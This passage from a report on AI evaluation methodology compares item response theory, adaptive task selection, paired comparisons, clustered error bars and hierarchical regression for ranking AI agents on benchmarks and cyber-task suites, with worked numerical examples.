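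| Method | Rank error, 10 questions | Rank error, 500 questions | Jumpiness, 10 questions | Jumpiness, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, success rate | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random questions, ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive questions, ability | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

Converting success rates to ability estimates improved the predicted ranks, especially with few questions. But with 500 random questions, the ability estimates were slightly less stable than the success rates, and only selecting questions adaptively made them much more stable. Earlier critics described a "false promise of item response theory" because it increased this instability. Hofmann and colleagues found the same increase in older methods that give every model the same short test, and they attribute it to the fixed choice of questions.

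Adaptive selection also largely avoided mislabelled questions. A random set of 100 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set. Adaptive selection might well avoid broken tasks in cyber suites too, where they are common, if the calibration is good enough to detect them.

Adding new models to a large sample seems to do little harm to the estimates. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* calibrated MMLU separately on two random sets of 500 models, and the two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.99. Dhar and colleagues found that questions chosen with the Rasch model predicted scores as accurately for models left out of the calibration as for models included in it, but questions chosen with the two-parameter model overestimated the left-out models' MMLU scores by about ten percentage points. Both studies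 drew the new models from the same pool as the old ones, which is an easier test than using a new generation of agents.

### Why the gains may be smaller on cyber tasks

Adaptive testing needs many tasks at every difficulty level. With thousands of questions, the program can always find another one near the model's ability. A suite of forty cyber tasks may have only five or six that challenge a frontier agent, so the program soon runs out of useful ones. In *SecProbe*, adaptive selection needed about 55% fewer tasks than random selection for the combined safety score, but only 23% fewer for the repair tasks.

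High rank correlations can make a short test look more precise than it is. Bulut found that ability estimates from 25 adaptively chosen SWE-bench Verified tasks had a correlation of 0.98 with estimates from all 500. Yet even 25 tasks perfectly matched to an agent's ability leave a standard error of 0.4 logits, or about ten percentage points for an agent that solves half the tasks. The correlation is high because the agents on that leaderboard vary widely in ability, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 logits. A test this short would be too imprecise to separate the leading agents.

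Calibration is expensive too. Running the same tests on 192 agents would cost about $350,000 in model fees at the average cost per agent of *CWE-bench*. Older models are often cheaper to run, but their results provide little information about hard tasks. An agent with a 2% chance of solving a task provides about a thirteenth as much information as one with a 50% chance.

Hofmann and colleagues also acknowledge that questions no AI model solved during calibration all get the same maximum difficulty. This limit matters most at the frontier, because a stronger new model will quickly reach those questions and the program can't rank them by difficulty. The researchers advise refitting the psychometric model regularly with fresh results, which brings back the problem of a changing scale.

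When evaluators update a suite, they may also change how they run or score it. Takayama and Shimizu compared 22 models that two leaderboards had tested on the same MMLU questions. One leaderboard recorded the probability a model gave to the correct option, and the other recorded whether the model's answer was right. Ability estimates from the second leaderboard tended to be higher, but the size and direction of the shift varied between models and subjects. Applying the same correction for the scoring rule to every model and subject would therefore have left errors in the comparison.

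One run on a hard cyber range can cost hundreds of dollars, so evaluators have a good reason to choose tasks carefully. They can get some of the benefit of careful selection without a fitted model, by not running beginners' puzzles on an agent that solves professional ones.

### Comparing agents on the tasks they share

Simpler statistics can solve some of the same problems. If two agents attempted the same tasks, an evaluator can compare them task by task. Suppose agents A and B both solve 16 of 40 tasks, A alone solves another 8, B alone solves 2, and both fail 14. A scores 60% and B 45%. Treating the scores as if they came from separate suites gives the 15-point lead a standard error of 11 points. Calculating the standard error from the difference on each task reduces it to 7.5 points, because tasks that are easy or hard for both agents no longer add noise.

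However, only a few tasks separate the agents. Two equally able agents would split ten such tasks 8 to 2 or more unevenly about 11% of the time, so A's lead could easily be luck. Bulut notes that when Liu and colleagues used paired tests on SWE-bench Verified, they could no longer rank its top agents.

Under the Rasch model, the logarithm of 8/2, or 1.4 logits, directly estimates the gap in ability. The task difficulties cancel, so the estimate needs no prior and doesn't depend on the other agents in the sample. For two agents on the same tasks, a paired comparison is at least as good as a full item response model and more stable when other agents are added.

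An evaluator can also chain such comparisons. If A leads B by 1.4 logits on one suite and B leads C by 0.5 logits on another, A's estimated lead over C is 1.9 logits. The errors add up along the chain, and B must have run in the same setup on both suites. Item response theory becomes worthwhile when many chains overlap, because it combines them all and gives more weight to the more precise ones.

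### Correcting the error bars

Clustered standard errors account for tasks that are not independent. The evaluator groups related tasks, such as those built from the same program, and calculates the standard error from how much results vary between groups. Suppose 40 tasks come evenly from ten programs, and results on tasks from the same program have a correlation of 0.5. The 40 tasks then provide about as much information as 16 independent tasks, so the standard error of a 50% success rate rises from 7.9 to 12.5 percentage points.

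An ordinary item response fit does not correct the error for related tasks. *Enough is enough*, which applies the method to about 1,000 mathematics problems, uses the information in the results to bound how precise an ability estimate can be. The real error can be much larger when tasks are related. A success rate with a clustered error can therefore reflect the uncertainty more accurately than an ability estimate with an ordinary error. Takayama and Shimizu combine the two methods, treating all the answers to one question as a cluster when they calculate the error in ability. They warn that this doesn't help when different questions are related, which would require larger clusters.

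Clustering can't change a ranking or link two suites. It also works poorly with few clusters, so it can't make a study of two or three cyber ranges reliable.

### Hierarchical regression

Hierarchical regression estimates many related quantities together and pulls each one towards the average of its group, most strongly where there are few data. If an agent has attempted only three tasks, its estimate stays close to the average for similar agents. The same pull gives a finite difficulty to a task that no agent solves.

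Bulut shows that a hierarchical regression with one term for each agent and one for each task is the Rasch model in another form, so this method is not really a rival to item response theory. Its practical advantage is that an evaluator can use standard software to add terms for the model, the scaffold or the type of task. Bulut's simulated leaderboards took an average of seven seconds to fit. The evaluator still has to keep the number of terms small, because twelve agents are too few to estimate separate effects for eight scaffolds and five types of task.

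Bulut also tested whether the regression predicts better than simple averages. For 36 agents whose model and scaffold had each appeared in other agents but never together, the regression's predictions of success rate on SWE-bench Verified were off by an average of 7.4 percentage points, compared with 7.2 for the average score of the same model in its other scaffolds. Every agent on that leaderboard had a result for the same 500 tasks, so the simple averages were already comparable. When agents have attempted different tasks, a simple average also depends on which tasks each agent attempted, and a regression with terms for the tasks can correct for that.
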